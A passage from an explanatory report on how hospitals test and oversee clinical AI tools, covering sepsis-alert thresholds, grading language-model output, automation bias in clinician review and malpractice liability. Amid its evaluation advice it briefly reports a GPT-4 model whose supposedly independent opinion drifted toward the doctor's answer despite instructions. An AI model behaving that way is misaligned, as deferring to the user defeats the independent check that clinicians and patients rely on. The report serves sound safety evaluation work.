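*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no formal guidance on silent trials and that methods vary widely. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Some hospitals already use silent trials to meet existing rules. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that first ran its software with the output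 hidden from radiologists, then used the results to adjust the settings and prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires.

The hospital should stop if accuracy on live data is clearly worse than on past records and the team cannot find and fix the cause. If the team does fix it, the corrected version needs a new silent trial.

### Choosing the threshold

The clinicians and nurses who will answer the alerts should choose the threshold, using figures that the analyst prepares. The Mass General Brigham data allow a comparison of two thresholds in the same patients. A score of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. A higher threshold caught 60% of cases and had a PPV of 20%. Per 1,000 visits, of which 29 involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, the results work out roughly as follows:

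| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 24 | 17 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 5 | 12 |
| Patients flagged without sepsis | 187 | 70 |
| Flagged patients per true case | 9 | 5 |

With the lower threshold, the tool finds seven more septic patients and gives 117 more false alerts, about 17 for each extra case. The choice depends on whether the staff think finding one more septic patient is worth 17 needless assessments. It may well be if an assessment is a nurse glancing at the vital signs, but it probably isn't if it means blood tests and a course of antibiotics.

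Statisticians formalise this comparison as decision curve analysis, which calculates a tool's net benefit:

Net benefit = (true alerts − *w* × false alerts) / number of patients

Here *w* is the harm of one false alert as a fraction of the benefit of one true alert. The lower threshold has the higher net benefit only if *w* is below about 1/17. The researchers found that the model was useful only where false alerts did little harm. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

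The team should also convert the figures into a daily workload. An emergency department with 100 arrivals a day would have about 21 flagged patients at the lower threshold and nine at the higher one. If it has one sepsis nurse per shift, the higher threshold may be the only realistic choice.

One threshold may not suit the whole hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18, twice that for all visits. Even at 18, the model would have flagged 36% of these patients.

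Muting repeat alerts reduces the workload but can hide an important alert. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert and found that the hourly AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert often silences a later alert that would have come just before the sepsis. The team should therefore test a muting rule on the silent-trial data before adopting it. It should also choose the threshold on one part of the data and confirm it on another, because the best threshold for one set of patients usually performs slightly worse on the next.

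The project should end if the staff cannot agree on a threshold that catches enough cases and creates a workload they could sustain for months.

### Checking subgroups

An analyst and the hospital's quality team should repeat the main measures for each age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and for each kind of ward. They need both sensitivity and the false-alert rate, because either can look acceptable alone. With a single threshold of 25 for all ages, the untuned model that Tuttle and colleagues tested caught 35% of septic patients under 34 and 67% of those over 69. Its false alerts were concentrated in the older group, which overloaded the staff caring for them.

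A lower threshold for young adults would probably catch more cases with a modest increase in false alerts. It would also make age an explicit part of the decision, so the hospital should document its clinical reasons under the section 1557 rule.

Small numbers limit what such checks can show. Only 54 septic patients were under 34, so the tool's true sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%. Sensitivity was 63% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, but with only 77 septic Black patients, a true gap of ten points could have gone undetected. Wong and colleagues, with many more cases, found no sign that the tuned model worked disproportionately badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. A small hospital may need to pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version and settings.

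Accuracy also depends on where in the hospital the patient is. At Mass General Brigham the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. In intensive care nearly everyone has abnormal readings, which makes it harder to pick out the patients with sepsis.

If a tool performs poorly in one subgroup, the hospital can still continue the project but keep the tool off the wards where it fails. The project should end if the tool performs poorly for the patients it was bought to help, such as those who develop sepsis on the wards.

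### Testing what a language model writes

The hospital tests a language-model tool in the same order but needs different methods to measure errors and set the pass mark. Clinicians from the specialty that will use the tool should do the grading, not the team that built or chose it.

Testing starts with a sample of the hospital's own records. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive patients, so that the sample includes muddled cases as well as textbook ones. Tests on invented cases can mislead. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, with 41 messages that doctors had written for testing. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of the real messages and 20% of the invented ones.

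The hospital must run the sample through the exact version it will use. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 breast cancer patients. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly. When the researchers compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, one setting lowered its accuracy to 92.1% and another to 65.1%. Results also varied by question. Accuracy on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% between systems. Newer models would probably score higher, but a hospital still cannot assume that a model with a good average will do well on the question its doctors ask most.

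Before seeing any output, the clinicians write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and which errors count as harmful. For a handover summary, the rubric might require every allergy, every drug started or stopped, and every result still awaited. It should separate harmless errors, such as the wrong day of the week, from errors that could change treatment. At least two clinicians should grade each output independently, and a senior colleague should settle disagreements. If the graders disagree often, the rubric is too vague and they should rewrite it.

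**Checking each statement.** Reviewers divide the text into single claims and look for each one in the record. "Started apixaban on 3 May for atrial fibrillation" contains three claims, about the drug, the date and the reason. McKinney and colleagues describe two tools, VeriFact and ACUEval, that use a language model to do this. The method finds invented and distorted facts but not omissions, so reviewers also have to check that the text includes each essential fact listed in the rubric.

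**Automated grading.** A second language model can grade thousands of outputs, whereas clinicians can read only a few hundred. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing a grader from a different model family, since models can give higher grades to text from their own family, and keeping the grader unchanged throughout the test. Clinicians should grade a sample of the same outputs to check whether the grader's results match theirs.

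Overall agreement with doctors is a poor measure of a grader when errors are rare. In the Finnish study, 2.9% of the best model's outputs contained a clinically significant error. A grader that approved everything would have agreed with the doctors about 97% of the time and caught none of these errors. The useful measure is the share of harmful errors the grader finds, and the hospital may have to plant known errors in some outputs to measure it. Older automatic scores that count the words an output shares with a reference text are even worse, because "evidence of a clot" and "no evidence of a clot" share almost every word but have opposite meanings.

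Running each case several times, and with the question reworded, shows how often the tool's answer changes. In the Finnish study, 0.96% of responses came from cases in which one wording produced a correct answer and another produced a clinically significant error. That share is small, but a doctor who sees only one answer cannot know that the other wording would have reversed it.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer over repeated runs. Without reference material, confidence averaged 95% on correct answers and 88% on wrong answers that could cause serious harm. Letting three models vote did not help either, and all three chose the same wrong answer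 on about 6% of questions. Measuring error therefore requires comparing a tool's answers with the record or an expert's answer, because repeated runs measure only how much the answers vary.

The same study shows why the hospital should count harmful errors separately. When the researchers let the models search reference material in several steps, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the rate of confident, dangerous errors stayed at 8.0%.

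### What a clean test allows

Suppose reviewers read 300 outputs and find no harmful error. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. With 300 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 1%. At Scout's volume of use, a 1% rate would mean about 800 harmful answers in eleven months. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would need 3,000 outputs without a harmful error.

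The rule assumes that the outputs are independent and that reviewers notice every harmful error. Ten summaries for each of 30 patients are not 300 independent tests, because one confusing chart can cause the same mistake ten times. If reviewers catch only half the harmful errors and find none in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

A team should decide in advance what performance it would accept. For example, Basu and colleagues required a tool to have both sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% to work without a doctor. Three doctors judged each of the 2,000 patient messages without seeing any AI output and found a safety hazard in 8.2%. The researchers set the thresholds on other messages and then froze them. No tool or combination passed, including those built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best balanced single tool scored about 59%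 on both measures.

One setup did meet a looser target that required high sensitivity and clinician review of every flagged message. It caught 85.5% of hazards by flagging 729 of every 1,000 messages. The remaining 271 messages contained 12 hazards, or about one in 23. A clinic using this setup to save reading time would skip about a quarter of its messages and still miss some emergencies. Later models may do better, but the clinic would have to repeat the test to find out.

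After this stage a language model also needs a silent trial. It writes summaries or lists of diagnoses from live charts, and reviewers compare them with what clinicians later established. The model must use only what was in the chart at the time. Reviewers should also compare its accuracy on short and long records. In the Finnish study the best model's accuracy fell from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest, and long records often belong to the sickest patients.

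The project should stop if the harmful error rate is above the agreed limit, or if the sample is too small to show that the rate is below the limit and the hospital cannot review a larger one.

### Piloting on a few wards

Ward managers run the pilot, and a named clinician must have the authority to switch the tool off. The hospital should choose wards that differ in staffing and patients, and compare them over the same months with similar wards without the tool.

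A pilot is too small to show whether patients survive more often. If two wards admit 300 patients a month and 3% have sepsis, three months will produce 27 cases. That is enough to see whether people use the tool as planned. For a sepsis alert, the team should record:

- how many alerts each nurse receives per shift, and how many get a response within the agreed time;
- how long patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics;
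- how many patients without an infection receive antibiotics because of an alert.

The last of these matters because false alerts can lead to unnecessary treatment as well as lost time. For a language-model tool, the team would instead record the errors staff report, the time they spend correcting the text and the requests the tool fails to answer.

The pilot may show that the score is sound but that staff respond poorly to its alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest having a bedside nurse screen flagged patients, or discussing them at a team meeting, to separate true alerts from false ones. A ward could test either arrangement before the hospital gives up on the tool.

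The clinician in charge should end the pilot early if an alert leads to serious harm or if staff are too busy with alerts to look after other patients. When the pilot ends, the hospital should not expand the tool's use if staff ignore most alerts or if the decision chosen at the start has not changed.

### Making the decision

The committee that oversees clinical software should make the final decision, and at least some of its members should have had no part in the project. The committee can adopt the tool, restrict it to the wards and patients for which it worked, or reject it. If the hospital wants to claim that the tool saves lives, it will need to run an outcome trial or have good evidence from one done elsewhere.

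Hospitals that still run the original Epic model now face a similar decision. At all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the new model performed better than the old one at every threshold. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, PPV was 7% to 14% for the old model and 13% to 26% for the new one. All four systems had first tuned the new model on their own patients, so a hospital that installs it untuned may gain less. They ran both models in parallel but showed staff the scores from only one, which is a practical way to compare an old tool with its replacement.

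If the committee adopts the tool, the committee should record the software version, the threshold, the muting rule, the wards covered and the results for each subgroup, so that staff can repeat the same tests after launch and compare the results.

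## Making clinician review catch errors

The American exemption for decision support and the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act both rely on a clinician to check a tool's advice. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls the assumption behind such rules fragile, because doctors who are short of time and attention must find errors in software whose workings they cannot see. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also regard vigilance as unreliable and propose designing tools to support it.

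Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on a tool's wrong advice, such as giving antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the tool did not raise it, such as not reassessing a feverish patient because no alert appeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks long before current AI. With a chart summary, copying an invented allergy into the notes is an error of commission, and missing a biopsy result that the summary left out is an error of omission.

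### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

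Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

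Everyone in that trial had access to AI, so it does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that suggests it is. The 223 health professionals who took part were less accurate when given wrong recommendations than when unaided.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. In a Spanish study by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point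 difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8% figure, though with so few cases it could be due to chance. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

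Other studies found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reported an automation bias rate of about 7%. In the trial of kidney cases, doctors almost never gave up a right answer when GPT-5 was wrong. They had already committed to an answer, whereas the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The rate depends on the task and on how the tool presents its advice, so a hospital cannot apply a published rate to its own staff.

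Clinicians also reject good advice. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*). A review process that makes clinicians suspicious of everything would lead to more of these errors.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a tool for years may become worse at the task the tool performs, and so worse at checking it. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some or all of the fall.

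A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their first. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout, but the estimate for them is still compatible with about a quarter lower odds of detection after the software was removed. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

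It is unclear whether doctors lose skill by using sepsis alerts or diagnostic language models. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) raises a related concern that a doctor who reads a summary may know the patient less well than one who wrote it, because people remember information better when they have produced it themselves.

### What clinicians in Kenya did with the advice

The Nairobi clinics in the large randomised trial had used an earlier version of their tool in 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from GPT-4o, and did so in 47% of consultations. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, randomly sampled consultations in which clinicians had asked for the longest form of advice. Kenyan doctors trained in the scoring method reviewed 1,469 of the sampled consultations, comparing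 the clinician's first note, the model's response and the final note.

Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the first notes (37%). The model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. It contained invented or inaccurate content in 50 encounters (3.4%), often because the model had misread an abbreviation. In 115 encounters (7.8%) it included a harmful recommendation, most often for an inappropriate drug. Reviewers rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

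In 917 encounters (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. Of the 115 encounters with harmful advice, 67 had that advice in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, the model's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's own first note. According to the detailed results, 67 of these risks were fully mitigated and 51 partly, although the abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated. In another 362 encounters, the model gave helpful advice about an existing risk but the clinician did not act on it.

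| Advice | Acted on fully | Acted on partly | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (115 encounters) | 25 (22%) | 42 (37%) | 48 (42%) |
| Helpful, about a risk in the first note (480 encounters) | 67 (14%) | 51 (11%) | 362 (75%) |

Clinicians thus acted on 58% of the harmful advice and about 25% of the helpful advice. (The paper gives 22% for helpful advice, apparently because it also counts risks that the model did not address.) One explanation is that clinicians mostly kept to what they had already decided, rather than being drawn to bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician "adopted" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing a plan. If so, the model's advice reassured clinicians when it was wrong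 and failed to change their plans when it was right.

That explanation may not cover the 78 minor concerns. At least one clinician did follow a harmful recommendation and prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. Confidence in the tool also played a part. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians interviewed from the same clinics lost confidence in it when it suggested drugs they could not get.

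Some of the figures are uncertain because most records had a single reviewer, one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of those were judgement calls. The study also had no comparison group without the tool. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. Still, 42% is a poor rejection rate for a safeguard, and the clinicians had been told that the tool could make mistakes.

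### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many false alarms begin to dismiss alerts without reading them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Overriding can become a habit, and clinicians then miss correct alerts too (*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). At one academic medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved.

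Those figures are for medication alerts, and the rates for sepsis alerts could be quite different, but sepsis tools also produce many false alarms and repeats. One children's intensive care unit had 895 sepsis alerts in three months, 54% of them repeats (*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*). At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, only one in 24 to one in 69 of the Epic model's above-threshold scores came in the four hours before sepsis onset.

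In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians gave sensible reasons for dismissing Epic's alert: it contradicted their own assessment, the team was already treating the patient for sepsis, it interrupted urgent care, or they were not the patient's main team. Only the first is a disagreement about the patient. The hospital can make the others less common by sending the alert to the right person and suppressing it once treatment has begun.

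A high override rate is not in itself a failure. If 12% of alerts are correct, clinicians with perfect judgement would dismiss the other 88%. The quality of their review depends on which alerts they dismiss. Suppose staff receive 200 alerts, 24 of them correct, and dismiss 150. If 10 of the dismissed alerts were correct, the staff rejected 140 of 176 false alerts (80%) but acted on only 14 of 24 true ones (58%). A hospital could not calculate either figure from the 75% override rate alone.

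Researchers have proposed ranking alerts by severity, asking for a reason when a clinician overrides a serious one, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, each has worked only in single-site feasibility studies. The learning software is risky because a doctor who wrongly dismisses one kind of alert would stop seeing it.

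### Designing the review

Recording a judgement before seeing the advice should stop clinicians from anchoring on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's answer at the start and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% using ordinary reference sources, then 82% after seeing the model's answer and revising their own. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but the group that saw the answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

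The trial had no planted errors, so it could not test the main reason for recording a judgement first. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so any arrangement that brought doctors' answers closer to the model's would have looked good. The kidney trial offers some support for answering first, which also leaves a record of whether the advice changed the decision. Answering first suits a list of diagnoses on a general ward but not a sepsis alert, which is meant to reach staff who have not yet thought of sepsis.

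Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's opinion, which was meant to be independent, seemed to drift towards the doctor's answer despite instructions against this. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software generate its list before it receives the clinician's entry.

The evidence for showing sources is mostly indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, which supports linking each claim to its source note. Epic's users complained that they could not review the patient without leaving the alert window, so the window should show the latest vital signs and laboratory values, with the time of each. Links do not reveal omissions, so the display should also state what is missing, for example that no lactate result is available.

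The same review found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 clinicians used a tool that charted a patient's risk over time and showed which factors drove it. They reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians used the charts to challenge the tool, while junior ones used them to organise their own analysis. The added confidence is a problem if it leads clinicians to check less.

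There is better evidence for showing clinicians when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which part of the signal helped. Models can also make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors more likely to accept it.

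The wording used to describe a tool's accuracy may also affect how many errors reviewers make. In an experiment with a simple image-sorting task, participants made errors on 13% of the hardest images when told that the AI was "20% wrong", 20% when told it was "80% correct", and 29% when told neither (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*). The participants were apparently not clinicians, but a hospital can change the wording at no cost.

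The software can also withhold its prediction when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 experiment with clinicians, found that withholding doubtful predictions reduced the damage from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more patients who had the condition. The display should state that the tool has no prediction, since staff may take a blank space as reassurance.

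Interruptive alerts get far more response than passive ones. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, randomised 596 neurology clinic visits by patients whom a model had flagged as at risk of attempting suicide. Clinicians decided to assess the risk in 42% of visits when the warning appeared as a pop-up and in 4% when it sat in a side panel. They documented an assessment after only 52% of the decisions that followed a pop-up. Documented assessments therefore occurred in 22% of pop-up visits, compared with 4% of side-panel visits and 8% of visits to the same clinics a year earlier.

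A pop-up will also prompt more action on false alerts, and each pop-up adds to alert fatigue. Clinicians and managers interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* thought the degree of interruption should match how critical the problem is. A sepsis alert with a decent PPV can justify a pop-up. A readmission score can go on a worklist that staff check when they plan their day.

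Clinicians need enough time for any of these measures to work. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it had few cases to judge from. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors more severe. Time alone is not enough, since the Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted planted errors. Hospitals should at least calculate how much staff time the reviews need and make sure someone is free to do them. An emergency department with 21 flagged patients a day needs three and a half hours of staff time if each review takes ten minutes.

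### Measuring whether review works

A hospital can learn little about its reviewers from routine data. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) examined a language model inside an academic medical centre's record system. Users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, and residents rarely gave any feedback, although they used the model often.

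Acceptance rates alone don't show whether clinicians are catching errors either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. They accepted 79% of the suggestions that differed from their own, and 96% of their final diagnoses in those cases were correct, so a high acceptance rate does not necessarily indicate blind deference. Overall, 384 wrong answers became right and 46 right answers became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the original right answer, so its suggestion is very unlikely to have caused the change.

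The most direct test of clinician review is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The Pakistani trial is a good model. A hospital should use copies of old records in a test system, because an error planted in a live chart could harm a patient. The reviewers should not have treated the cases they are shown, and most of the advice should be correct.

Suppose 20 doctors each review ten chart summaries. Two contain a false statement that would change treatment, two leave out an important finding, and six are correct. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

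| Summaries | Number reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a false statement | 40 | Doctors caught 34 (85%) |
| With an omission | 40 | Doctors caught 18 (45%) |
| All with an error | 80 | Doctors caught 52 (65%) |
| Correct | 120 | Doctors wrongly rejected 12 (10%) |

The overall catch rate of 65% has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points either way, and more if a few careless doctors account for most of the misses. It also depends on the hospital's decision to plant equal numbers of each type of error. If the hospital tested the tool on its own records and found that 80% of the harmful errors were omissions, the expected catch rate would be 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 85%, or 53%.

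The hospital can then estimate how many errors reach patients. If the tool writes 2,000 summaries a month and 1% contain a harmful error, that is 20 errors. If reviewers catch 53% of them, nine or ten get through. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, because doctors reading the chart unaided also miss things. To find out how many, the hospital needs a second group of doctors to review the same records without the summaries, as the Spanish study did with its hidden suggestions.

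An audit of this kind probably overstates how well clinicians catch errors, because the reviewers know they are being tested and 40% of the summaries contain an error, compared with 1% in real use. AHRQ warns that people become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong. To check the result against real work, the hospital can take harmful errors that its quality team has found in the tool's past output and count how many the clinician had corrected before signing the note, much as the Kenyan reviewers did. For sepsis alerts, it can review a random sample of both dismissed and accepted alerts, along with some septic patients for whom no alert appeared.

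The team should set the lowest acceptable catch rate before the audit, as it does for the tool's accuracy. If reviewers fall short, the hospital can change the display and repeat the audit. If they still miss half the omissions, the hospital should stop treating their signature as a safeguard against omissions and let staff use the summaries only for tasks in which someone also reads the full chart.

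## Who is liable when the advice is wrong

When a tool's wrong advice contributes to an injury, the patient may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital and the developer, and has to prove something different against each. In the United States most of these claims fall under state law, and courts have decided few that involve clinical software. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, found little case law on AI tools and no clear framework for claims against their developers. Lawyers therefore have to apply older liability rules to these tools.

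An invented case shows how those rules work. A 64-year-old man is on a general ward with a kidney stone. At 10 pm his temperature is 38.6 °C and his heart rate is 112. The hospital's sepsis tool gives him a score of 19, below the threshold of 25 that the hospital has set, so no alert appears. The doctor on duty sees the readings, prescribes something for the fever and orders no blood tests. By 6 am the man is in septic shock. He survives but needs dialysis for the rest of his life.

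### The claim against the doctor

Malpractice is a form of negligence. The patient must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, that this caused the injury, and that he suffered harm. He must show that each is more likely than not. Nobody would seriously dispute the duty or the harm here, so the case depends on the standard of care and causation.

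The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Each side calls expert witnesses to describe this standard. The patient's expert would testify that fever and a fast heart rate in someone with a kidney stone suggest an infection behind the blockage, and that a competent doctor would have ordered blood cultures and a lactate test. If the jury accepts this, the missing alert is no defence, because the doctor had seen the readings. If the man's temperature and heart rate had been normal, few doctors would have ordered tests, and his doctor would probably not be liable even though the tool had missed a real case.

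Causation is often harder to prove. Suppose that 30% of patients in this condition lose their kidneys even if treatment starts at 10 pm, and 45% do if it starts at 6 am. Of every 45 patients who lose their kidneys after late treatment, 30 would have lost them anyway, so the delay explains only a third of the injuries. On those figures alone, the patient cannot show that the delay was more likely than not the cause. He could still win by showing that he differed from the average patient, for instance because surgeons could have drained his blocked kidney that night. Some states also let patients recover part of their damages for losing a chance of a better outcome.

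The tool matters mainly as evidence of what the doctor was thinking. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, advise clinicians to write down their reasons when they accept or reject a tool's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the reason should be something other than the suggestion itself. A note that reads "no sepsis alert" would hurt the doctor in this case because it gives no clinical reason for waiting. If the note instead recorded that the fever had a likely cause and that a nurse would repeat the readings at midnight, the jury could assess the doctor's judgement.

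Etkin and Joralemon also argue that the standard of care may come to include asking patients about advice they got from chatbots. In a 2024 survey they cite, 21.5% of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. Hospitals already have to ask what a patient is taking, but staff may not learn that a patient has stopped a prescribed drug. If the man had stopped an antibiotic at home on a chatbot's advice, a doctor who never asked would have missed a reason to suspect infection.

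### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

A sepsis alert is advice to consider sepsis, and staff may read the absence of an alert as advice that they need not. The table shows the doctor's liability under current malpractice law.

| | Doctor follows the tool | Doctor rejects the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | The patient gets suitable care, so there is rarely an injury to sue over | An alert appears, but the doctor orders no tests and the patient suffers harm. The doctor is liable if a competent colleague would have ordered them, and the ignored alert helps the patient's case |
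| Tool is wrong | No alert appears, the doctor orders no tests and the patient suffers harm, as in the invented case. The doctor is liable if a competent colleague would have ordered them anyway | No alert appears, but the doctor orders tests and finds the sepsis. The patient has no injury to sue over |

A doctor who gives antibiotics because of a false alert is liable for a severe reaction if a competent colleague would not have given them. Whenever a patient is harmed, liability depends on usual practice, and the tool's advice changes little.

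Some legal scholars conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an analysis of eight scenarios, which varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right and whether the doctor followed it. Doctors faced liability only if they departed from the standard of care and an injury resulted. The analysis therefore called confirming existing decisions the "safest" use of AI.

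The legal protection for usual practice matters most when a tool detects a problem the doctor has missed. Suppose an alert appears for a patient who looks well and whom most doctors would only watch. A doctor who waits is following usual practice and will probably be protected, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. A doctor who starts a strong antibiotic is departing from usual practice and may be liable if the alert was false and the drug damages the patient's kidneys. Doctors are therefore safest legally if they act only on alerts they already agree with, but then the alerts don't help patients.

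The argument applies better to treatment than to tests. Ordering a lactate level after an alert hardly departs from accepted practice and rarely injures anyone, so a doctor can respond to most sepsis alerts that way without much legal risk. The argument applies more strongly when a language model recommends an unusual drug or dose.

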